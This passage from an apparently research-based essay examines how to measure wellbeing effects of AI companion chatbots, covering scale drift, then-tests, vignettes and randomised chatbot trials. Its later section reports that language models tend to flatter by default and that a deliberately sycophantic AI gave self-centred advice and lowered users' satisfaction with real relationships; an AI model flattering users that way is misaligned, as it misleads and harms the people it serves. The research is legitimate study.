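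The link between traces and wellbeing is also loose. A new baby, for example, will reduce a woman's sleep and her evenings out without necessarily making her life worse. Medicine has a similar problem with self-reports, but a doctor can check for high blood pressure with a cuff, while nobody has a test that shows whether a life is going well. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports of their health with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. Yet they also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality well, so a person can be a good judge of her general condition and still miss something specific.

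Diagnosing adaptive preferences also risks paternalism. Khader warns that outsiders may blame someone's psychology for the effects of a practical constraint, as when the companion user sees her friends less because she now works nights. They may miss a trade-off, such as giving up some dinners to save money, or fail to recognise a good life that differs from their own. Robeyns cites the development researcher David Clark, who found only limited support for the claim that poor people's preferences adapt to their circumstances.

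*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational and uses a different test, in which the person's own appraisal is decisive. If the companion user considers how she came to prefer quiet evenings and stands by the preference, it counts as her own. This respects her judgment, but her appraisal is another self-report, and a year with the app may have changed the standards behind it.

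Defenders of outside measures can answer that recording something doesn't overrule anyone. A researcher who notices that the companion user's dinners have halved in number can tell her so and ask what she makes of it. Khader similarly recommends that development workers discuss a suspected adaptive preference with the people concerned before trying to change anything.

Researchers could also let users choose the standard in advance. Before she starts using the app, the companion user would list what she wants to protect and how much of it, such as dinner with friends at least four times a month and seven hours of sleep a night. A year later, the researcher would compare the records with her list. If she has dinner with friends only once a month, she has fallen short of a standard she set before the app could influence it.

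She may still have changed her mind for good reasons, and the list can't show whether her earlier or later self is right. Using the list means judging her life by her old priorities, just as keeping the original weights does. Researchers can at least report the shortfall alongside her current opinion of it. The list helps less with people who had already lowered their hopes. A woman who had given up on having friends before she downloaded the app would probably leave them off it.

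## Can a change in scale use be detected and corrected?

If the companion user's wellbeing fell from 60 to 50 while she became a point more lenient, her two ratings of 6 don't show the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to ask her other questions, and health researchers and economists have developed several.

### Asking her to rate last year again

The then-test, which Howard's team used on its trainees, adds one question at follow-up. After the companion user rates her life now, researchers ask her to rate her life a year ago by her current standards. Suppose she says 7.

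Her original rating of that year was 6, so she has become a point more generous (7 − 6 = 1). The plain comparison gives a change of 6 − 6 = 0, and the corrected one gives 6 − 7 = −1. The correction works because she gave both of the ratings in it on the same day, with the same *a*, which cancels:

(a₂ + bW₂) − (a₂ + bW₁) = b(W₂ − W₁) = 0.1 × (50 − 60) = −1

The correction can reverse a result. In *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, Rees, Clarke and colleagues (2005) visited 55 newly diagnosed men and 43 of their partners at home, and returned after three and six months. They asked people to re-rate their earlier state without trying to recall their old answers. Partners' average distress about the cancer rose from 6.5 at three months to 7.2 at six months, so they seemed to be getting worse. But at six months they re-rated their three-month distress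 as 9.0, and by that standard they had improved by 1.8 points.

The then-test probably overcorrected these patients' scores. Their distress averaged 4.4 at diagnosis, 3.2 at three months and 2.6 at six months. Each time they looked back, they thought they had been worse than they had said, and the corrected improvement was 2.2 points in each three-month period. If the scale had only shifted, the two improvements would add up to 4.4, which would leave these men with no distress on the scale they started with. That is hard to believe six months after a diagnosis of advanced cancer. Rees and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to have improved with treatment, or wanted to please the doctor. An interviewer was also present while the men filled in the forms.

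*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) reviews 11 methods for studying response shift and sets out the assumptions behind the then-test. At follow-up, people must apply the same standard when they rate their current state and re-rate their earlier one, and they must remember the earlier state accurately. Most of them must also have shifted in the same direction.

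### Asking her to rate someone else's life

Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, rely less on memory because the companion user has the description in front of her when she rates it. Suppose one describes Maria, who has a steady job, sees her friends once a week and is often tired in the evenings. The user rates Maria's life 5 at the start and 6 a year later. Because the description hasn't changed, a researcher would conclude that the user's scale has shifted by one point. Subtracting that point from the user's second rating of her own life gives 6 − 1 = 5, one point below her first rating.

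Gary King and three colleagues proposed this approach in 2004 to compare people who use a scale differently. They made two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that she rates Maria's life by the same rule as her own. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the story the same way, apart from random error. In a study of change, she also has to understand it the same way on both dates.

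The story leaves most of Maria's life blank, and readers fill in the gaps, often from their own lives. After a year with the app, the companion user may picture Maria chatting to a companion app in the evenings and think she is less lonely. The economist Angus Deaton has also objected that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own. He pointed out that response consistency can be tested, because someone whose life matches the story should give it the same rating as her own life.

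A change of values causes a different problem. If the companion user now cares less about friends, she may rate Maria's life higher for that reason, without becoming more lenient. Sébille and colleagues classify a change in vignette ratings as a sign of reprioritisation, not rescaling. In that case, a researcher who subtracted the point would remove a change in what she cares about.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid these objections by using pictures. They define a calibration question as one that should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 Americans online to rate, from 0 to 100, how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region of an invented continent was. The survey also included nine vignettes and 33 questions about people's own wellbeing.

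People who rated the pictures higher also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but any correlation here is striking. For the vignettes it was 0.39, though part of that could come from people reading their own lives into the stories.

A researcher needs at least two calibration questions, because a scale can stretch or shrink as well as shift. Suppose a story about a hard life moves from 2 to 3, while a story about a very good one stays at 8. From the first story alone, a researcher would take a point off the companion user's 6 and get 5. The line through both stories is

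new rating = 1.33 + 0.83 × old rating

and on that line her 6 today corresponds to 5.6 on her old scale. She has lost 0.4 points, not a whole one.

Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction on height and weight, which can be measured. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and also gave their height in feet and inches. The standardised coefficient linking the two, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, rose from 0.49 before the correction to 0.85 after it. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

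Their follow-up survey is more directly relevant to drift. In it, 2,472 people answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. The team estimated that 55% of the variation between people in how high they set their ratings was persistent, as was 89% of the variation in how widely they spread them. Since nearly half of the variation in how high people set their ratings was temporary, researchers can't calibrate someone once and rely on the result for a year. Temporary differences don't necessarily add up to drift, however, because some people will be rating more generously than usual while others rate more strictly.

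Pictures can miss a change in how people rate one particular subject, which is a serious weakness for research on AI. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is general, meaning that it affects ratings of all kinds, and the rest is specific to a subject. A companion app may make a woman rate her friends more strictly without changing how she rates the darkness of a circle. To detect that, researchers would need a calibration question about friendship, such as a vignette about a friend who rings back the next morning, and the objections to vignettes would apply again.

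### Comparing her answers with one another

Frans Oort's method, published in 2005, requires no extra questions. It can be used on any questionnaire with several items, as long as enough people have completed it twice. Oort used structural equation modelling, in which statisticians treat the answers to several questions as partly the result of one thing that they can't observe. For question i at time t, the model is

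Rᵢₜ = aᵢₜ + bᵢₜWₜ + eᵢₜ

This is the reporting function again, with a separate *a* and *b* for each question. The extra term *e* is whatever else affects the answer, including chance.

If every *a* and *b* and the spread of every *e* are the same at both times, the questionnaire has measurement invariance over time, and any change in the average answers comes from *W*. To check this, researchers fit one version of the model that keeps these values the same and another that lets them change. If the second version fits clearly better, they look for the values responsible, let only those change, and estimate the change in *W* again. A change in each kind of value indicates a different kind of response shift.

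| What changes between the surveys | How researchers interpret it |
|---|---|
| *a* for a question | Rescaling that moves everyone's answers up or down |
| The size of b | Reprioritisation |
| Which questions have a b above or below zero | Reconceptualisation |
| The spread of e | Rescaling that stretches or shrinks the scale |

The last three are easy to confuse. In the equation for a single life-satisfaction question, a smaller b meant a compressed scale, while here it means that one part of life has come to matter less. Sébille and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake one for the other.

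A more basic limitation is that researchers can recognise a shifted question only by comparing it with questions that didn't shift. Suppose a group of AI companion users averages 6 on each of four questions at the start. Their wellbeing then falls by 10, which should lower every average to 5. The table shows the averages a year later if people have become a point more lenient on some questions.

| Question | Lenient on none | Lenient on one | Lenient on three | Lenient on all four |
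|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Work | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Home | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Health | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Likely conclusion | Wellbeing fell | Wellbeing fell, and people rate friends more generously | Wellbeing is stable, and people rate health more strictly | Nothing changed |

With one lenient question, the method works. With three, researchers get the story backwards, because they assume that most of the questions kept their meaning. With four, they have nothing to notice. A rise of 1 in every *a* exactly offsets a fall of 10 in W:

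(a + 1) + 0.1 × (W − 10) = a + 0.1W

The model fits equally well with or without the shift, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The method therefore can't detect general leniency, which is the kind of rescaling the companion user shows in this example.

It can also raise false alarms. Sébille and colleagues imagine patients who report less acute pain at follow-up, although their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have come to judge acute pain differently, or they may have taken painkillers that relieve only acute pain. A chatbot might really make people feel they have more company without making them feel less left out. In a loneliness questionnaire, that benefit would look like a response shift in a single question.

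### Rebuilding the past from memory

Economists have recently applied the logic of the then-test to surveys of whole populations. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2022) proposed using people's memories of their past life satisfaction to estimate how their use of the scale had changed. The memories came from a question about whether people were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Unemployment and widowhood changed people's use of the scale the most, but correcting for such changes rarely altered the sign or statistical significance of a result.

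A question with three answers says little about the size of a change. In their 2026 paper, Prati and Senik instead use ratings of the past on a 0 to 10 scale. In their model,

reported satisfaction = (latent satisfaction − k) / d

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since the first survey, and d is how much the scale has stretched. They can't estimate both from one recalled rating. They therefore do the calculation twice, first assuming that the scale only shifted and then that it only stretched or shrank. In both cases they add 0.12 to the recalled rating, because people in their two-week memory test recalled their lives as that much worse than they had said.

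For the companion user, who gave a 6, then another 6, and now rates last year as 7, the two calculations are:

shift only: latent satisfaction now = 6 + 6 − 7.12 = 4.88

stretch only: latent satisfaction now = 6 × 6 / 7.12 = 5.06

Either way she has lost about a point.

Prati and Senik applied this to American polls from 1959 to 2008 in which people rated their current lives on the Cantril ladder and said where they had stood five years earlier. On average, people rated their earlier lives 0.74 points lower than their current ones. Yet the average rating of current life rose only from 6.59 in the first five-year period to 7.11 in the last, and some of that rise coincided with a change of survey. Easterlin's paradox is based on this nearly flat trend. After correction, average satisfaction in the last period comes to 12.7 points on the 1959 scale if the scale had only shifted, and 17.2 if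 it had only stretched.

The top of the 1959 scale was 10, so the average American in 2008 would have been living better than the best life Americans could imagine in 1959. Prati and Senik caution against concluding that American happiness more than doubled.

Small errors also build up in such a series, because each period is linked to the one before. In the shift-only version, the nine links add about 0.62 points each. If people's memories were 0.74 points too low on average, instead of 0.12, the correction would disappear. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found a rise. But they measured the 0.12 error over two weeks and applied it to memories of five years ago. To defend this, they asked 557 people in the UK to recall their income one and two years earlier, and found that the average error didn't grow with time. But people can look up or work out a past income more easily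 than a past feeling. The two-week error in satisfaction was also much larger in a South African sample, at about 0.45.

The correction can lower the figures too. In Germany, reported life satisfaction rose slightly from 7.61 in 2019 to 7.69 in 2020, the first year of COVID-19. But Germans who were asked in 2022 to look back rated 2019 at 7.17 and 2020 at 6.58, so the corrected series falls by about 0.6 points. These respondents may have remembered how 2020 felt, or they may have reasoned that a year of lockdowns must have been bad.

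The French data are better in one respect, because people answered during the pandemic. They rated their lives 6.72 in 2020 and gave the year before the same rating. The corrected series falls by about 0.1 points, but the entire fall comes from the 0.12 that Prati and Senik add for faulty memory.

In Ukraine, the gap between original and remembered ratings is too large for that to matter. The average life rating was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during the Russian invasion, but people surveyed in 2023 remembered their lives five years earlier as a 6.56 on average. After the correction, the average falls by between 1.4 and 2.0 points over the five years instead of barely changing.

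Prati and Senik also tested whether corrected changes reflect people's lives better than uncorrected ones. Among 990 people in the UK, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 10% to 11% of the variation in corrected changes, compared with 3% for uncorrected changes. Corrected changes also correlated more strongly with people's own view of whether life had got better or worse (0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.34).

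This evidence is weaker than it looks because people reported the events, recalled their earlier satisfaction and said whether life had improved all in the same survey. Someone who has just been promoted may assume she used to be less satisfied, which would produce the same results without any rescaling. Predictions of later behaviour are more convincing. In German data from the 1980s, corrected changes predicted marriages and births in the following year better than uncorrected changes did, and the two predicted the end of unemployment about equally well.

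### Why memory can't settle the argument with adaptation

Prati and Senik don't claim to have refuted the hedonic treadmill. The companion user's three ratings show why they couldn't have.

Suppose she adapted and never changed her scale. Her wellbeing dipped and is back at 60. When a researcher asks about last year, she may imagine how much she would enjoy last year's dinners with friends now that she expects so little company, instead of trying to remember how she felt then. If she answers 7, the then-test would show a loss of one point, although she feels as good as she did a year ago. Easterlin explained people's low ratings of their own past in the same way, but with rising expectations instead of falling ones.

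Adaptation and rescaling can both produce a 6, another 6 and a 7, so they remain "observationally equivalent" even with the extra question. Prati and Senik describe the plain series as correct if nobody rescales and the corrected series as correct if nobody adapts. Both assumptions are extreme, so they think the truth is probably in between. The companion user's loss would then be between zero and about one point. Under either assumption, her 7 means that she now sees last year's life as better than this year's.

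Vignettes could in principle separate adaptation from rescaling. If she has only adapted, her rating of Maria should stay at 5, and if she has rescaled, it should rise to 6. But she may also judge Maria's life by her own lowered expectations, and then adaptation would raise the rating too. Benjamin and colleagues leave the study of adaptation after correcting for scale use to future research.

### How far to trust people's memories

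*Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people remembered more improvement than their earlier answers implied, but unhappy people exaggerated their decline.

*Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), an earlier version, gives the details for Britain, based on 111,894 answers from 20,269 people. Each year people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 and answered the same question about change that Kaiser used. The change they reported matched the change in their ratings only about 46% of the time. Of those who gave the same rating twice, as the companion user did, 38% said their satisfaction had changed. Among people who gave a 6 both times but reported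 a change, 91% said they had become more satisfied.

Some of these people were right. A woman whose satisfaction rises from 5.1 to 5.4 will answer 5 both times and can truthfully say that she is more satisfied. But small unrecorded changes should be declines about as often as improvements, so they can't explain why so many more people reported an improvement than a decline.

A then-test calculates the corrected change by subtracting the new rating of the past from the rating now. Most people remember the past as worse than it was, so the number subtracted is too small and the result is too favourable. If the companion user rates her past 6.88 instead of 7, her measured loss shrinks from 1 to 0.88. If she rates it 6, the loss disappears. In a typical sample, a then-test will therefore tend to hide harm from an AI product or exaggerate its benefits.

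Among unhappy people it will do the reverse. Suppose a lonely man rates his life 3 both times and nothing has changed, but he remembers last year as a 4. The then-test will show a one-point loss that never happened. This could matter a lot for companion apps if they attract people who are already unhappy. The same problem weakens the correction for Ukraine, where the average rating was below the middle of the scale. People there may have remembered 2018 as better than it was, and adding 0.12 to their recalled ratings makes the estimated fall larger still.

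The error also depends on the outcome researchers are trying to measure. If an app makes people happier, they will tend to remember their past as worse than it was, and the benefit will look larger than it is. Harm will also look larger than it is, because people whom the app makes unhappy will tend to remember their past as better than it was.

All of this assumes that memories differ from old ratings because memory fails, but Kaiser used the same kind of mismatch to estimate rescaling. Prati and Senik interpreted it as biased recall in 2022 and mostly as rescaling in 2026. Their two-week test is a reasonable attempt to separate the two explanations, but it gives one average for everybody, and their earlier work implies that the error differs between happy and unhappy people.

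People's memories of how satisfied they were can be useful even when they are biased. In *Why you should measure subjective changes*, Kaiser and Prati compared asking people directly how their satisfaction had changed with subtracting an earlier rating from a later one. The direct answers were more sensitive to life events, tracked changes in objective benefits more accurately and depended less on people's mood that day. A researcher studying an AI product could add such a question at almost no cost. For a fuller correction, Prati and Senik recommend asking people in every annual survey to rate their life now and their life a year ago, and in at least one survey their life two weeks ago, to estimate the memory error in the same population.

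We can trust the direction of a corrected change more than its size. These corrections assume that people use the scale roughly linearly, so that each step represents about the same difference in wellbeing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested how mild departures from linearity would affect more than 40,000 published estimates. The signs of the estimates hardly ever changed, but comparisons between the sizes of different effects became unreliable.

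### What if she never noticed?

People can sometimes tell that their standards have changed. When Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years, 42% said it was higher and 20% lower. Only 30% thought that their ideas of both the best and the worst possible life had stayed the same. The question may have led some people to report a change, since it came with an example about rising income expectations.

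These methods can work even if the companion user doesn't notice that her scale has changed. In a then-test, she only has to remember how she felt last year and rate it again, and a vignette doesn't require her to remember that.

The problem is much worse if she never noticed her wellbeing falling. She will rate both this year and last year 6, so the then-test will give a change of 0. She will still rate Maria's life 5, so the vignette will also give 0. Oort's method has a better chance of detecting the decline, because she may rate her sleep or energy a little lower each time without connecting this to a worse year. If most of the answers fall across a group, researchers will see the decline even though none of the users noticed it.

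| Method | What researchers need | Works if users didn't notice their scale changing? | Works if users didn't notice their wellbeing falling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | One extra question at follow-up, and accurate memories | Yes | No |
| Vignettes and calibration questions | The same stories or pictures at every survey, at least two of them | Yes, if the stories or pictures capture the change | No |
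| Oort's method | Several questions and a large group, with most questions keeping their meaning | Only if a minority of the questions shifted | Partly, if their answers to specific questions fell |
| Retrospective correction | Ratings of the past at each survey, and an estimate of memory error | Yes | No |

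## Does random assignment cancel the drift?

All of these corrections rely on assumptions that can fail, such as that people remember accurately or that everyone understands a story in the same way. A randomised trial seems to avoid this problem because researchers don't need to know how people's scales have moved, as long as they have moved equally in the group that got the AI product and the group that didn't.

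### What cancels and what doesn't

Let Δ stand for the average of the AI group minus the average of the control group at the end of a trial. Everyone still turns wellbeing into a rating by the rule R = a + bW, with the same fixed b. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

ΔR = bΔW + Δa

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so ΔW is the true effect of the product. Δa is any difference that has since developed in how leniently the two groups rate. If a mild winter or boredom with the questionnaire shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount, Δa stays at 0 and the drift cancels. But if the product itself makes its users rate more leniently or more strictly, which is called treatment-induced rescaling, Δa is no longer 0, and the researchers will count it as part of the product's effect.

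Suppose using a companion app for a year lowers people's wellbeing from 60 to 56, while the control group stays at 60. Suppose also that b is 0.1 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| | App group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent wellbeing | 56 | 60 | −4 |
| Rating if nobody's scale moves | 5.6 | 6.0 | −0.4 (−0.20 SD) |
| Rating if everyone becomes 0.5 points more lenient | 6.1 | 6.5 | −0.4 (−0.20 SD) |
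| Rating if app users also ease their standards by another 0.3 points | 6.4 | 6.5 | −0.1 (−0.05 SD) |

The half-point of leniency that both groups share cancels out when they are compared. The extra 0.3 points of leniency among app users, equal to 0.15 SD, hides three quarters of the loss. A larger trial would estimate the biased effect of −0.05 SD more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias.

If users' standards were slightly easier, by 0.25 SD, the app would appear to benefit them. Conversely, if the app did no harm but made users' standards stricter by 0.15 SD, researchers would find a 0.15 SD loss in wellbeing that never happened.

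The 0.15 is invented but not unrealistic. Sawatzky and colleagues found a larger typical recalibration in patients, although some of it would presumably have occurred in a control group too. A shift in only one group also has a precedent in Howard's experiment on assertiveness, where only the women who took the training revised their view of where they had started.

Random assignment can work even when people use the scale differently. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that when people's reporting functions differ arbitrarily but independently of the treatment, the difference in average answers is still a combination of the true effects with only positive weights. So if an app harms everyone who uses it, the comparison will show harm, though not necessarily its true size.

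A change in b is harder to deal with. If b falls from 0.1 to 0.08 in both groups, the difference in the table shrinks from −0.4 to −0.32 points. Shared drift can therefore shrink an effect but can't create one. If b falls only among app users, even a tiny drop can mislead. At a wellbeing of 56, a fall from 0.1 to 0.097 would lower their average rating by about 0.17 points, or 0.08 SD.

### Can researchers tell whether only one group has shifted?

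Statisticians call the assumption that Δa is 0 an exclusion restriction, meaning that the treatment does not affect the errors in people's answers. In *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, Fu and Green (2025) point out that three well-known textbooks on causal inference do not discuss at length how researchers measure outcomes. Fu and Green recommend using several different measures of the same thing, partly because this lets researchers check some of their assumptions.

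Suppose a trial of a companion app asks about satisfaction with friends and about loneliness. The researchers use ordinary differences between people, and a third measure to allow for noise, to work out that loneliness answers move half as much as satisfaction answers when social wellbeing changes. If the app lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points by making people's social lives worse, loneliness should rise by about 0.1. If satisfaction falls by 0.2 but loneliness doesn't change, the app must have affected the satisfaction answers in some additional way.

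The app could have made people stricter about their friends, or it could have made conversations with friends duller without making anyone lonelier, which would be a real loss. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), which analyses trials of antidepressants, treats the same two possibilities as mathematically equivalent. The check also fails if the app changes people's standards for both questions in the proportion that a real effect would produce.

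Psychotherapy is a good place to look for treatment-induced rescaling because therapists often try to change how patients see their lives. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) re-analysed four trials. Two tested online therapy for insomnia, one tested group therapy about meaning in life for cancer survivors, and one tested online therapy for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The team expected to find response shift only in the treated groups. They found signs of it in every treated group, but also in some control groups, where it was weaker or went in the opposite direction. Accounting for it changed the results only marginally.

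This is fairly reassuring about therapy, but less so about AI. The therapies had medium to large effects, so a shift that hardly mattered there could still be larger than an effect of 0.05 or 0.10 SD. Verdam and colleagues also used Oort's method, which can't detect a change in leniency that affects all the questions, and they left out patients who had attended too few sessions. In the diabetes trial, they analysed 54 of the 130 people assigned to therapy and 92 of the 125 in the control group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

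They also cite a less reassuring study of students who had cognitive behavioural therapy with their school counsellors. Recalibration made the treatment look more effective against depression than it was. The study had no control group, so the same recalibration might have occurred without the therapy.

### What the chatbot trials compared

The choice of control group determines which shifts cancel. In the four-week trial of 981 people that Phang and colleagues summarised, everyone used ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Comparing these groups cancels any rescaling that ChatGPT causes in all its users, but it also cancels any harm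 or benefit they all share.

The differences that remained were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the estimated effect was 0.03 for personal conversations compared with open-ended ones, and −0.03 to −0.04 for the two voices compared with text. These estimates adjust for how long people spent with the chatbot each day, which weakens the randomisation because people who spent the same time in different groups may be different kinds of people. Average daily use was 4.4 minutes for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice, so at six minutes a day the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users.

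The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for where they started. But participants chose how long to spend, so this result doesn't come from random assignment. Their daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28. Heavy users may have used ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month, and how they rated themselves may have drifted differently from how light users rated themselves.

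In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups completed the same four surveys, so any effect of answering repeatedly should cancel when the groups are compared. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale about relationships and belonging. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the study would usually have missed a difference of 0.20 SD.

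The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the people playing word games, and the gap was similar on day 14. By day 21, the difference was no longer significant. Psychologists often define loneliness as a gap between the social contact people have and the contact they want, so a chatbot could make someone lonelier just by making her want more. That would be a real change in how she feels, but the surveys can't distinguish it from rescaling, in which she only describes the same wish for company more strongly.

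The trial also gives a reason not to ask users directly whether a chatbot has helped them. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their social lives (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), but how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their social health scores.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran a larger trial in which people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. The control group did nothing except answer questions, and rated their loneliness once a day. Of the people who completed the week, 314 were in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group. On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.6 before the sessions and 30.7 after them, a drop of 0.20 SD.

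The control group's loneliness ratings fell by about 1.4 points a day with no chatbot. Without a randomly assigned control group, researchers might have credited that whole decline to the AI. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt caring, which would make the fall a real improvement. Some of it may also be drift, if people started answering differently with practice.

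Random assignment probably didn't cancel the drift perfectly. The chatbot group answered the questions twice as often, and 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. The results were similar when the team included the dropouts or matched people by demographics.

The relief also seems to have been short-lived. The control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Over the whole week, chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their sessions, so by the next day they were apparently about as lonely as people without a chatbot. The published article, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions in loneliness" in its abstract. Rescaling probably doesn't explain a drop within 15 minutes. A wish to please the researchers is a more likely explanation, since people answered the same questions immediately before and after a friendly chat. But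 in another of the team's experiments, people who answered only after their chat were less lonely than those who had used a very limited chatbot, so remembering an earlier answer can't explain the whole effect.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) looked for an effect that lasts longer than a session. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes their trial of 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another randomly chosen student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam felt less negative afterward than those who wrote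 in a journal, but after two weeks their loneliness had not fallen any more than the journal writers' had.

The students who texted each other had an advantage because they first met briefly in person. Most students also weren't very lonely to begin with, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Still, what the students did afterwards supports their ratings. A third of those paired with another student exchanged contact details, while very few of the others kept chatting with Sam.

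The simpler explanation for the trial's result is that the chatbot, Sam, had little lasting effect on loneliness. In principle, Sam could instead have made students less lonely while also making them stricter about what counts as good company. A true benefit of 0.15 SD would look like no effect if stricter standards shifted students' answers by the same amount in the other direction. Sam did express more empathy than the human partners, so students could have come to expect more, but nothing in the trial suggests that two such effects cancelled.

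### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best case for studying treatment-induced rescaling in AI, because the effect they propose is close to people adopting a stricter standard. They recruited US adults representative in age, gender and ethnicity, randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI, and analysed 1,364 of them.

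People assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each about a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics so that the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs used the same OpenAI model. Language models tend to flatter by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove any affirming language from the neutral AI's answers. After each conversation, people rated how they felt and how well the AI understood them. Weekly surveys also covered their lives outside the study.

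The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 0.19 points (0.20 SD) lower than the neutral group did. Time spent with others differed by only 0.03 SD, which could easily be chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not one of the four main outcomes they designed the trial to test. Three of those four, including how understood people felt by other humans, showed no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The satisfaction result remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but it needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

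The comparison also doesn't show which AI caused the difference. The group without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones, so we can't rule out that the neutral AI made people more satisfied with their friends, for example by helping them see the other side of an argument.

If we take the 0.19 points at face value, either people's social lives got worse or they rated them by a higher standard.

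Their social lives may have got worse, because the sycophantic AI gave more self-centred advice than the others did and people said they were more inclined to act on it. Someone who follows advice to stop helping a friend may well find the friend colder next week. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the team also tested whether people thought less of whoever they had been arguing with after talking to the AI. They found no increase in blame, although only after a single conversation.

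The case for a higher standard rests mainly on how the AI compared with people. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Both groups felt about equally understood by people, so the gap must have been smaller mostly because participants felt more understood by the sycophantic AI. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. How understood participants felt by the AI did not account for the difference on its own.

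Another of the team's experiments points in the same direction. People who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal problem expected it to take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them (0.18 SD). They hadn't discussed the problem with that person since talking to the AI, so the change must have been in their expectations.

But the 41% is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the size of the gap, and both the gap and the satisfaction ratings come from the same people's judgments. Anyone who had become stricter in judging other people would report a smaller gap and less satisfaction, even if neither caused the other. However, if participants had become stricter about people in general, they should also have given lower ratings of how understood they felt by others, and those ratings barely changed (−0.08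 SD, which could be chance). So if participants did raise a standard, it was probably a fairly specific one.

A higher standard could also cause a real loss, as it does in the adaptation model when someone's reference point rises. A woman who is used to an AI that grasps her problem at once may really feel bored and frustrated when her sister needs ten minutes to understand it. The unchanged amount of time with others doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because she could keep seeing her sister under any of them.

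### What to measure as well

A few extra questions in each group could separate these possibilities. At the end, researchers could ask everyone to rate the same vignette, such as an evening with a friend who is kind but keeps checking her phone. They could also send prompts during the day asking participants about their mood and who they are with. They could ask a friend or relative of each participant how their time together has been. The table shows how the sycophantic group should differ from the neutral group in each case.

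| | Their social life got worse | It stayed the same, but they enjoy it less | They enjoy it as much, but rate it more strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the vignette | Same | Probably lower | Lower |
| Mood when with friends | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Friends' reports | Worse | Same, at least at first | Same |

Researchers can estimate Δa from the vignette and subtract it. If the sycophantic group rated the described evening 0.15 points lower than the neutral group did, only 0.04 of the 0.19 points would be left as a loss in wellbeing. The usual objections to vignettes apply. In the case in the middle column, subtracting the estimate would remove a real loss, so researchers also need the mood ratings.

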